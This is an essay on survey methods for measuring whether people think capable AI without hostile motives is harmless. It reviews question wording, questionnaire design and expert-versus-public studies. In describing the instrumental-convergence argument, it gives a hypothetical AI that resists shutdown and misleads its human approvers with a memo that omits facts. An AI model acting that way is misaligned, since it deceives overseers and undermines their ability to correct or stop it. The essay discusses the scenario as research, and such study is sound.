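Leaving out all examples also changes the answers. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes surveys that ask people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, but answering only "technology" does not count. The 24% is about half the share who agreed with the AIMS statement that extinction from AI is likely. The surveys differ in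 many ways, and the Observatory's sampled only about 300 people. Still, asking about AI gives people an idea that many would not have thought of themselves, and the idea that a machine needs no motive to do harm is less familiar than the idea that AI might kill everyone.

### Wordings that nobody seems to have tested on this belief

Several other features of a question could easily change how common the belief appears. General survey research and the meaning of the words indicate the likely direction of each effect, but provide no measurement of it.

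**"Could" and "would".** More people should agree that a machine without hostile motives "could" seriously harm people than that it "would", because "could" requires only a possibility. The imaginary respondent B, who puts the chance at 5%, would say that such a machine could do serious harm but probably would not. Asking about "would" therefore groups B with A and C, who think the chance is zero, and makes the belief that such machines would be harmless look more common than it is. Asking about "could" separates B from A and C, but people thinking of an absurdly remote accident may also agree.

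The wording "decides to" suggests a motive, which is the same fault as in the CBS News question about models that act on their own "to harm people". "Causes harm" also covers accidents and people who misuse the machine. Agreement should be higher with "causes", but some of it will come from people who are thinking of criminals. In a related experiment, researchers varied the humanlike language in texts that people read before answering, but this doesn't test the verb in the question.

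Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. It tends to be stronger when a question is hard or people don't care much about it, and a question about the motives of future machines is likely to be both hard and remote from daily life. Suppose that 40% of people believe a machine with no hostile motive would be harmless, 40% reject this, and 20% agree with any statement. If the survey uses the statement "A machine with no hostile motive would not seriously harm people", 60% will agree and the belief will look like a majority view. If it instead uses "A machine with no hostile motive could still seriously harm people", 60% will again agree, and at most 40% will appear to hold the belief.

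The AIMS results may contain some acquiescence. Of the people with an opinion, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. These add up to 105%, so if roughly the same people had opinions on both, at least 5% agreed with both. A person could consistently hold both views by expecting somebody to use a controllable AI to end the world, but few people can have had this in mind. The supplement also included the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and an opposite version beginning "I oppose". Anyone who agreed with both was very probably agreeing out of habit or not reading closely.

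A forced choice between two opposite statements should remove most of the bias toward agreeing, because respondents cannot agree with both. But people with no view must still choose a side, and they may choose the first statement they read or the one that sounds more cautious.

More people usually say they don't know when a survey offers that answer than when they have to volunteer it. The effect should be large for a belief that many people have never considered. In GovAI's survey, about 11% of those asked said they didn't know whether AI needs careful management, while about a quarter of those asked said they didn't know whether it would create or destroy jobs.

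How researchers treat "don't know" answers can create or remove a difference between countries. 82% of Americans agreed that careful management is needed, compared with 88% of people in a 2017 European Union survey. But 12% of Americans said they didn't know, compared with 5% of Europeans. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both places (82 ÷ 88 and 88 ÷ 95).

The main AIMS survey in 2023 shows how leaving out a "not sure" option can change the answers, though the questions were about sentience. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% said yes, 23.8% said no and 38.0% were not sure. When asked how many years it would take, with no "not sure" option, only 10.0% said it would never happen. The same people's average estimate of the chance of sentient AI within 100 years was 64.1%. The unsure group evidently gave quite high estimates when they had to give a number, since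 they would have had to average 68% even if everyone who said yes had answered 100% and everyone who said no had answered 0%.

A "don't know" option would keep guesses out of a measurement of the belief. It could also hide people who hold the belief but have never put it into words, since they may honestly answer "don't know" the first time someone asks them.

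## Designing questions that isolate the belief

No published survey seems to have the right questions, so a researcher measuring the harmless-by-default belief would have to write new ones. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018) set out the usual steps in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*: define what you want to measure, draft questions, test them on a few people, try them on a few hundred, and check that the answers measure what you intended. Their examples come mostly from health research, where people report what they know about their own lives, such as whether their family has gone hungry. But many people have never considered what a machine without hatred or ambition would do, so some will make up an answer on the spot.

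### Defining the belief and drafting questions

A researcher can define the belief too narrowly. Asking only about machines without emotions, for example, would miss people who think ambition or a malicious user makes a machine dangerous. Answers can also reflect something outside the definition, such as trust in off switches. Both faults reduce construct validity, the degree to which a question measures the intended belief.

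Boateng and colleagues recommend drafting questions both from theory and from what people say in interviews, and writing at least twice as many as the final survey needs. For this topic, the theory would come from Omohundro, Bostrom and their critics, and the everyday wording could come from remarks like the one about "humans with bad intentions" in the Civiqs survey.

Typically, five to seven experts who did not write the questions then judge whether each question fits the definition. The panel should include people who accept the belief and people who reject it, since they only have to agree on what each question measures. If LeCun's supporters think a question is about safeguards and Russell's supporters think it is about goals, the researcher should rewrite it.

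### A model questionnaire

The following questionnaire is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. Everyone first reads this introduction:

> Imagine an AI system that does nearly all office work better than people. A company gives it a long task and lets it work for a year without close supervision. "Serious harm" means at least 100 people die. A "hostile reason" means that the system hates people or wants power over them, or that somebody built it, or is using it, to hurt people.

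1. What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the system will cause serious harm during the year?
2. What is the chance that there will be a hostile reason?
3. Suppose there is a hostile reason, even if you think this unlikely. What is the chance that the system will cause serious harm?
4. Suppose there is no hostile reason. What is the chance that the system will cause serious harm?
5. Why did you choose that number for question 4?
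6. Imagine that a system like this runs a city's water supply. One night it cuts off a hospital, and patients die. Which explanation seems most likely?
   - The system hated people or wanted power over them.
   - Somebody used the system to hurt people.
   - The system broke down.
   - The system was working properly, and cutting off the hospital helped it with its task.

Question 4 measures the belief, but someone who answers 0% to both questions 3 and 4 probably just trusts human control. Question 5 checks that interpretation.

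Every part of this wording could mislead respondents. The phrase "without close supervision" may alarm people, but without it many would assume that somebody was watching the machine and answer on that basis. The definition of a hostile reason also leaves out a felt will to survive, which is a special motive. Adding "or wants to survive" would be worse, because people would then also rule out machines like Omohundro's chess robot, which is the case the two sides disagree about.

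The examples in question 2 can shift the answers. According to *The samplr package*, which describes software for modelling human judgement, people give lower probabilities when a question includes unlikely examples than when it includes likely ones. Hatred may strike people as unlikely and criminal use as likely. The question also combines the machine's motives with people's motives, and a respondent could easily forget one. A longer survey could ask about each separately.

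Question 3 will seem absurd to someone like respondent B, who rules out a special motive. B may refuse to answer, or may type 0% to mean that the situation could never arise, but that 0% would look like trust in human control.

The hardest decision about question 4 is whether to explain how a machine without a hostile reason could do harm. An example such as "by taking resources it needs for its task" could suggest the idea to people, as GovAI's question about machines acting against their users' values may have done. But without an example, many people will think only of breakdowns, so a high answer will be weak evidence of what they believe about machines that work as intended. A researcher could give the example to a random half of the sample and measure how much it changes the answers.

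Question 6 must not call the event an "accident", since that word rules out intention. It also has a less obvious fault. It starts from harm that has already happened, so it measures the chance that there was a motive, given the harm, which is a different quantity from the chance of harm without a motive. Take someone who gives 30% for a hostile reason, 40% for harm with one and 10% for harm without one. This person clearly doesn't hold the belief. But the chance that a hostile reason lies behind a given disaster is, on their own figures,

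(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.12 ÷ 0.19 = 63%

Respondents could sensibly blame hatred or a criminal for the deaths at the hospital. Question 6 is more useful for finding out whether people choose the last explanation at all, since the FrameWorks interviewees mostly talked about bad actors and glitches.

### Think-aloud interviews

Researchers can find many of these faults through cognitive interviewing. In a think-aloud interview, people say what they are thinking as they answer. Interviewers can also probe, for instance by asking people to repeat the question in their own words. Boateng and colleagues suggest 5 to 15 interviews over two or three rounds, or until new interviews reveal little.

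In *Please speak in Hindi*, Taluja, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) tested 118 draft questions about mobile phones in 101 interviews in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, and had to revise almost all of them. They chose people with little schooling because such people were more likely to expose weak questions. Interviewers read out each question exactly as written, recorded an answer, and then asked what the person thought the question meant. After each day of interviews, the team met to rewrite what people had misunderstood, then tried the new version on different people.

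One draft question was whether the person owned a mobile phone, followed by a request not to count old handsets they no longer used. Some people said no, then explained that they did have a phone, but it was new. They had remembered only part of the question. Someone who forgot the words "no hostile reason" in question 4 would repeat their answer to question 1, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that motives made no difference to them.

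Taluja and colleagues also found that people forgot instructions given in an introduction, and that they heard questions with the same structure and only small differences as repeats. The model questionnaire has both an introduction and similar questions. A researcher could repeat the definitions each time and tell people that questions 3 and 4 are opposites. Or they could give question 3 to one random group and question 4 to another. Nobody would then hear an apparent repeat, but the researcher could only compare group averages and couldn't say which individuals hold the belief.

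The interviewer should listen above all for people who reject the condition that the machine has no special motive. A person might answer 30% to question 4 and explain that any machine so clever would end up wanting power. That answer puts the motive back in, so it doesn't measure the belief. Another person might answer 1% because "they'd just unplug it", which doesn't measure the belief either.

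*Bridging language barriers in developing valid health policy research tools* lists critics' objections to interviews like these: the samples are small, the setting is artificial, and the interviewer's views can influence the findings. Asking people to explain their answers may also prompt them to think about machines more carefully than they would in an ordinary survey.

### Checking what the answers measure

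The researcher would next try the questions on a larger group. Boateng and colleagues cite two rules of thumb, ten people per question or 200 to 300 people in total, and add that a larger sample is always better.

Methodologists usually check that people who score high on one question in a scale tend to score high on the others. That test makes no sense for questions 1 to 4, which measure different things. Respondent C gives 80% for a motive and 0% for harm without one, and those answers are compatible. To run the test, a researcher would need several versions of question 4, perhaps about machines that run a power grid, a drug laboratory and a bank. Boateng and colleagues suggest considering dropping a question if its correlation with the others is below 0.30. They also advise repeating the survey with the same people later. Someone who answers 2% in March and 40% in June was probably guessing.

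Consistent answers could still come from general worry. Frightened people may well give high numbers to everything, as in the Clearer Thinking study. Answers to question 4 should correlate less with a standard measure of worry than with one another. Some correlation with worry is natural, because harm without a motive is part of the overall risk. The gap between a person's answers to questions 3 and 4 might be a better test, since fear raises both.

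Researchers can also check question 4 by comparing groups whose views they already know. People who have defended instrumental convergence in print should give higher answers than people who have argued that machines need a drive for dominance to be dangerous. If they don't, the question is faulty.

Researchers must also decide what to do with people who say they don't know. *Adult respondents’ perceptions of child abuse and formal child-protection institutions*, a survey in Palestine and Jordan, treats these answers as missing in its main analysis and as a neutral midpoint in another. A midpoint would not work here, because it would turn "I don't know" into a 50% chance of at least 100 deaths. It would be better to report the share of believers as a range, counting none of the unsure respondents as believers at the low end and all of them at the high end.

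### Checking whether one person's answers fit together

The first four answers also allow a coherence check. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* defines coherence as conforming to the axioms of probability theory. Suppose someone gives 30% for a hostile reason, 40% for harm with one and 2% for harm without one. By the formula for splitting a risk estimate, their overall risk should be

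0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.12 + 0.014 = 13.4%

But the same person answered 20% to question 1. Their overall answer has to lie between 2% and 40%, whatever the chance of a motive, so 20% isn't impossible. It just doesn't match. Changing any one of the other answers would fix it:

| Answer changed | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hostile reason | 30% | 47% |
| Chance of harm with one | 40% | 62% |
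| Chance of harm without one | 2% | 11% |

Only the last change affects whether the person holds the belief, and the mismatch gives no hint about which answer is wrong.

Perhaps none of them is. If the person rounds to the nearest ten, 30% could stand for 34% and 40% for 44%. Those figures would imply an overall risk of 16.3%, which also rounds to 20%.

The person may instead have averaged the two probabilities. *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* argues that people tend to add and average probabilities when the rules of probability require them to multiply. The average of 40% and 2% is 21%, close to the person's answer of 20%. Someone who averaged could still believe that a hostile reason is only 2% likely, even though their answer doesn't reflect that belief.

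Or they had different things in mind for different questions. They might have thought of criminals when answering question 1, then forgotten them when estimating the chance of a hostile reason.

Such mismatches are common. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012) asked 39 people for the chance of one event, the chance of another, and the chance that both would happen. On average, people gave 15% for the United States opening its borders to everyone, 46% for English becoming its official language, and 26% for both, even though the chance of both can't be higher than the chance of the first alone. Overall, 56% of the sets of answers broke the rules of probability.

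People broke the rules somewhat less often when they estimated the separate events first (51% of the time) than when they began with the combination (62%). This suggests moving question 1 to the end. But people would then have read about machines with and without hostile reasons before giving their overall estimate, which could change it. Randomly varying the order would show how much.

People may find it easier to judge probabilities in words than in numbers. In a second experiment with only 18 people, Khemlani and colleagues found errors in 68% of judgements on a scale from 0 to 100 but in 34% on a seven-point scale from "impossible" to "certain". Part of the improvement is artificial, because a coarse scale hides small inconsistencies. Verbal ratings also can't be multiplied, so they don't allow an exact coherence check.

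Many respondents will find percentages difficult. In *“R” you getting this?*, a survey about how infections spread, only 42.1% of 1,168 people answered all three test questions about numbers correctly. People also tend to avoid the ends of the scale. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that people remember or imagine a few cases, count them, and move their estimate away from the extremes because a few cases are weak evidence. In a simple version of the model, someone who imagines ten machines with no hostile reason, none of which does harm, adds one harmful case and one harmless one, and so answers 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%. If this is right, a strict cutoff of 0% would miss some people who hold the belief.

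However, this hedging would not explain the example. Suppose it pulled each of a coherent person's probabilities a tenth of the way towards 50%. If they started from 30%, 40% and 2%, they would report 32%, 41% and 6.8%, which imply an overall risk of 17.7%. The overall risk they reported would be slightly lower, at 17.1%.

The survey in *Touching beliefs* collected probabilities on a touchscreen and had almost the same structure as questions 1, 3 and 4. On average, people gave themselves an 87% chance of being alive in ten years, 47% if they had diabetes and 95% if they didn't. The overall figure lies between the other two, as it should, and only 1.3% of people gave inconsistent answers about life with and without diabetes. People can evidently answer "suppose" questions, at least about an illness they have heard of, but machines with no hostile motive are much less familiar.

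The simplest way to deal with a mismatch is to show it to the respondent: "Your other answers suggest about 13%, but you said 20%. Would you like to change anything?" If the respondent then raises one of those other answers from 2% to 11%, the researcher has learned something important. The researcher should keep the original answers too, because people may change a number just to remove the mismatch.

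### How many people to ask

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding an example to question 4 reduces the share of people who answer below 5%. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the researcher expects with each wording. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if the wording makes no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For shares of 50% and 40%,

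n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 = 384.2

The researcher would therefore need about 385 people per group, or 770 in all. If a fifth of people say they don't know, each group has to start with about 480.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more people. Distinguishing 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 per group. In their last Corion experiment, with roughly 725 people per group, Pauketat and colleagues found an effect of roughly d = 0.11 on average scores for autonomy. Detecting an effect that small would take about 1,300 per group.

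### Which people to ask

Saying what share of a country holds the belief requires a probability sample, such as Pew's, in which the researcher selects people at random from nearly the whole population. In an opt-in sample, such as those from Prolific, people volunteer, usually for money. Weighting can correct an opt-in sample for age or education, but neither weighting nor a larger sample can correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, people who enjoy online surveys may well have read more about AI than others of the same age and education, and so be more likely to have come across the argument about instrumental convergence.

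An opt-in sample is often good enough for comparing two wordings, because random assignment keeps the comparison fair. Opt-in samples are also cheap, which matters when each comparison takes hundreds of people. A sensible plan would be to settle the wording with opt-in samples and then pay for one probability sample.

Careless respondents are a problem in either kind of sample, and paid volunteers have a reason to hurry. If one person in ten chose at random among the four explanations in question 6, those choices would add 2.5 percentage points to each explanation. That could double the measured share of a rare answer, though it would hardly affect a popular one.

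### Asking in other languages

Translators usually check a question by back-translation, in which someone translates it back into the original language and compares the result with the original. Taluja and colleagues did this during a week-long workshop with researchers who knew the region, but people still misunderstood many of the questions. The first Hindi translation of "chance" or "likelihood" was one of the failures, and Questions 1 to 4 all depend on that word. Scales from "very positive" to "very negative" also made little sense to people, so replacing percentages with words may not solve the problem everywhere.

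People can understand a concept differently from what a question intends, even when the wording is right. Many of those interviewed used WhatsApp and YouTube but didn't consider this using the internet. Similarly, people in one country might count chatbots as an "AI system" while people elsewhere think only of robots. The everyday word for "reason" may suggest a conscious wish in one language and just a cause in another. A machine that cuts off a hospital to save water has a reason in the sense of a cause, so speakers of the two languages could answer question 4 differently even if they agreed about machines.

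Each language therefore needs its own interviews. *Cross-cultural translation and linguistic validation of the eating motivation survey*, about older adults in China, cites advice to hold 20 to 30 interviews in total, with at least five in each round. Until researchers have done this, the translations could easily be the cause of a difference between two countries' results.

### Language models as respondents

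Interviews and probability samples are expensive, so some researchers have asked language models to answer as if they were members of the public. A researcher might tell a model that it is a 60-year-old nurse from Ohio and give it the questionnaire. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes early work in which prompts like this reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys. Later studies found that the simulated answers could misrepresent how much people differ and changed with the order and labels of the options.

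*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) argues that what a simulation must get right depends on its purpose. A realistic average would not be enough here, because measuring this belief would require the simulation to reproduce the gap between people's answers to questions 3 and 4, and testing wording would require it to react to wording changes as people do.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives reason to doubt that models can stand in for human survey respondents. The researchers gave 37 models a questionnaire about attitudes and engagement, used each model's answers to learn how to predict a performance score, and tested the predictions on real people. For 20 of the models, the predictions were worse than giving everyone the average score. Some models also agreed with statements less readily than people did and others far more, so a researcher could get different results by choosing a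 different model.

The largest relevant survey of models is Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In November 2026 he asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. If simulated members of the public agreed with one another as closely as these models did, a survey of them would miss nearly everyone with an unusual view.

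Kauk asked the models for their own estimates and didn't tell them to imitate ordinary people, so his results are only indirect evidence about simulation. But they show how far a model's answers can be from the public's. When the models had to name the most likely cause, they chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time and almost never chose malicious use. Americans polled by Quinnipiac worried much more about people using AI to do harm. The comparison is rough, because the models were explaining extinction and the poll covered harm in general. The "loss of control" option included both machines that pursue a badly chosen objective too far and machines that come to seek power, so it doesn't distinguish harm without a special motive from harm with one.

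About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters or experts. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' training. Bostrom, Russell and their followers are among those who have written most about this subject. A model trained on their writing could easily give a higher answer to question 4 than someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence, which would make the harmless-by-default belief look rarer than it is.

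*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) concludes that researchers must test simulated respondents before relying on them. For this belief, researchers would first have to survey people to get answers to test the simulated ones against. Even then, some of the answers may come from chatbots, because a paid participant can paste a hard question into one and copy the reply. An unusually large number of answers close to 10% would be one sign of this.

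## What AI experts believe and how the public differs

AI experts disagree about existential risk, which makes it harder to compare their views with the public's. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it close to zero. In a larger survey that Field describes, roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

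These are overall risk estimates, so they reveal no more about motives than the public's estimates do. But two studies have asked AI researchers about the reasoning behind the estimates.

### The shutdown argument in 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five were recommended.

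One question was about instrumental convergence, though it didn't use the term. Researchers heard the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous. In one version, an AI runs a company and needs people to approve its plans. It notices that its plans fail when people stop it, so it writes them a memo that leaves out some facts. Gates explained that nobody had given this machine a survival drive. The researchers were therefore very nearly asked whether a capable machine without a special motive could be dangerous.

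Of the 91 researchers who responded, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid and 51 said at some point that it was invalid, so at least 15 said both. The main analysis counted anyone who ever called the argument valid as accepting it, which gives 60%. If it had counted anyone who ever called the argument invalid as rejecting it, at most 40 of the 91 (44%) would have accepted it. The interviews therefore can't show which side had a majority.

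The most common reasons for rejecting the argument were that nobody would design a system's objective in a way that caused this problem, and that people or other AI systems would keep watch. LeCun made both points in his debate with Stuart Russell. Neither implies that a machine must hate people or want power before it can hurt them. A researcher who relies on oversight may agree that the machine has a reason to resist shutdown and reject only the claim that this is dangerous. The question combined these two claims, so some of the people who called the argument invalid probably accepted one of them.

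Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI than about machines pursuing the wrong goals, so some researchers, like the public, think first of human malice.

The numbers are rough because one person did most of the coding and nobody checked all of it. The interviewees also gave their opinions after hearing the argument, often in some detail, so their answers can't show what they would have said about such a machine beforehand. About half of those who answered a follow-up five or six months later said the conversation had lastingly affected their beliefs.

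### Field's survey of 111 experts

Severin Field used these interviews to write a questionnaire. He had the language model Claude extract the main objections from 42 transcripts and turned the top nine into statements for experts to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of them had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts, and recruited most of his safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, 16% in industry and 9% in AI safety.

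The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This table shows each professional group's average rating of the statements most relevant to harm without a motive.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
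| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

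The 51% who expect self-preservation drives to emerge are not a reliable measure of how many accept instrumental convergence, because the statement is ambiguous. Omohundro used "drive" for a tendency that follows from having almost any goal. Someone who has never read him could agree while imagining a machine that feels a will to live, which is a special motive, and someone who has read him could disagree because the tendency isn't spontaneous. This ambiguity may be why safety researchers hardly differ from academics here, even though the two groups differ so much about the off switch. There were also about ten safety researchers at most, so their averages could easily be off.

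Experts who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. We would expect this if some experts believed that a machine without goals is harmless. But the experts who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that people can always turn AIs off, so trust in human control could explain the same pattern.

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. This probably oversimplifies their views, because he linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, and at that level many experts could still combine the two worldviews. The average industry respondent leaned towards agreeing both that AIs will have no drives of their own and that drives for self-preservation will emerge.

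Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. For instrumental convergence, 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, and probably more. Field's abstract mistakenly reports that only 21% "had heard of" it.

Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. But the first group had only about 23 people, so the 12-point gap could be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, the reason may be that worried people read more about the dangers. People can also accept an argument without knowing its name. In the interviews, 30 researchers who had not heard of AI alignment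 (the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want) still accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended.

In the last part of the survey, each person read one of four texts and rated how plausible and convincing it was. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction and served as a baseline. Russell's text, about the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, was rated highest. But Field found no statistically significant differences in how the texts changed people's beliefs. Only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only very large effects. The texts also differed in style, age and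 author, so even a clear difference in their effects would not have shown which argument convinces experts most.

Some of the experts' written comments sound much like the public's. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate people, as in films. This rejects one special motive but doesn't address whether a machine could be dangerous without it. Another expert thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which still attributes the danger to malice, but in people rather than machines.

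### Asking both groups the same questions

Neither of those studies included the public. The largest direct comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 U.S.-based experts between August and October. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. When asked about AI in daily life, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts said they were more concerned than excited.

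The gap between the public and AI experts depends heavily on the subject. More of the public (64%) than of the experts (39%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the public was also more worried about losing human connection. But about equal shares of both groups were highly concerned about inaccurate information (66% of the public and 70% of the experts) and biased decisions (55% each), so the experts' general optimism doesn't mean that they expect less harm of every kind. Harms like these can occur without malice, but Pew's main report doesn't compare the two groups' views on what would make a machine dangerous.

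*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that question by asking about 71 short scenarios. The researchers surveyed 1,100 members of the German public, after removing poor-quality responses, and 119 academics who work on AI, mostly in Germany. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on measures including how likely each was to happen within ten years and how risky it would be for them personally. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

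| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| has its own consciousness | −51.7 | −10.7 | 27.4 | 51.0 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 | 23.3 | 39.3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |

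The public found the first four scenarios much more likely than the experts did, but the experts were more certain that criminals would misuse AI and thought such misuse riskier. An expert who says that AI is less dangerous than people fear may therefore mean only that machines won't turn on us by themselves.

Both groups thought people were more likely to lose control of AI than AI was to see people as a threat. Some respondents could apparently imagine losing control of a machine that is not hostile. But the loss-of-control scenario doesn't mention harm, and a machine without a special motive could also see people as a threat if they might switch it off before it finished its task. So the two scenarios don't cleanly separate machines with a special motive from those without one.

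The ratings have other weaknesses. Each person rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each one. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so the wording was not exactly the same. The risk ratings are also hard to take literally, because the public rated a conscious AI as riskier than one that destroys humanity. People may have been taking into account how unlikely each scenario was, or reporting how uneasy it made them.

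Brauner and colleagues found that the public's likelihood ratings covered a narrower range than the experts' did, and suggested that experts have a more nuanced view. The range may also be narrower because many members of the public didn't know and chose an answer near the middle. On the six-point scale, the answer just below the middle converts to −20, almost exactly the public's average rating for the destruction of humanity. If many people chose that answer because they were unsure, their uncertainty explains part of why the public appears more fearful than the experts.

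The third comparison uses a direct question about whether feelings make a machine dangerous. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers from around the world for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, which includes seeing things and feeling pain. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

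This result fits the idea that people think a dangerous machine must have a mind, but someone could agree with the statement without thinking that. A person who gives a 30% chance of serious harm from AI that feels and a 20% chance from AI that doesn't would agree, even though they think a machine without feelings can be dangerous. Respondents may also have assumed, as people seem to have done with Corion, that a machine that feels would make its own choices. Nearly half of the researchers agreed with the statement, so the idea is common in both groups despite the 13-point difference between them.

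Dreksler and colleagues also found that most members of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. The public's view could make the harmless-by-default belief harder to measure, because some people may struggle to imagine a highly capable machine that feels nothing. If a survey asks them to suppose that a machine is capable but has no emotions, they may picture a less capable machine, or one that does have emotions.

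### How the public can be more worried and still hold the belief

People who are more worried about AI than experts might seem less likely to assume that machines are harmless by default. The formula for splitting a risk estimate shows why this doesn't follow. Take two invented groups. The typical member of the public gives a 40% chance that a machine will have a special motive, a 50% chance of serious harm if it does, and no chance if it doesn't. The typical expert gives 10%, 50% and 4%. Their overall estimates are

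Public: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0 = 20%

Experts: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 8.6%

The public is more than twice as worried as the experts, but only the public believes that capable machines would be harmless without a special motive. If both groups learned that a particular machine had no such motive, the public's estimate of the risk would fall to zero and the experts' to 4%, leaving the experts more worried.

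The figures are made up, but parts of the pattern appear in the data. The German public gave higher ratings than the experts for a conscious AI and for an AI that considers humans a threat, which suggests that the public may also expect special motives more often. The American public was more likely than researchers to think that feelings make AI more dangerous. Nobody measured the last factor, P(harm given no motive), in both groups. The typical expert and the typical member of the public might both put it at zero, in which case the experts would be less worried only because they think special motives are less likely.

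A comparison of experts and the public can therefore reveal three kinds of gap. A gap in level is a difference in how much harm or benefit people expect. A gap in mechanism is a difference in what they think would cause the harm. A gap in confidence is a difference in how sure they are. The studies measured these very unevenly:

| Study | Level | Mechanism | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interviews* | Not systematically | Experts only: whether the shutdown argument is valid, and why | No |
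| Field | Experts only | Experts only: goals, self-preservation and off switches | No |
| McClain and colleagues | Both groups | No | Partly, through the share who are unsure |
| Brauner and colleagues | Both groups | Indirectly, through the choice of scenarios | No |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Both groups, but mainly for whether AI will have experiences | Partly: whether experience makes AI more dangerous | Yes, for the forecasts |

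Experts are more confident than the public on some questions about AI but not others. A third of the public told Pew they weren't sure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, while at most 9% of the experts gave neither answer. But when Dreksler and colleagues asked for forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience, median confidence in those forecasts was 52% among the public and 51% among researchers. Experts may be surer about how AI will affect their own lives, which many already know something about, than about a question philosophers haven't settled.

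### Who counts as an expert

Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on the Pew study, said in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that "there's no definitive source of who is an AI expert". Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 conferences covering business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Dreksler and colleagues invited only people who had published in leading technical venues. Brauner and colleagues accepted anyone with more than a year in AI who claimed at least basic knowledge, and only 57 of their 119 experts described themselves as experts or recognised authorities.

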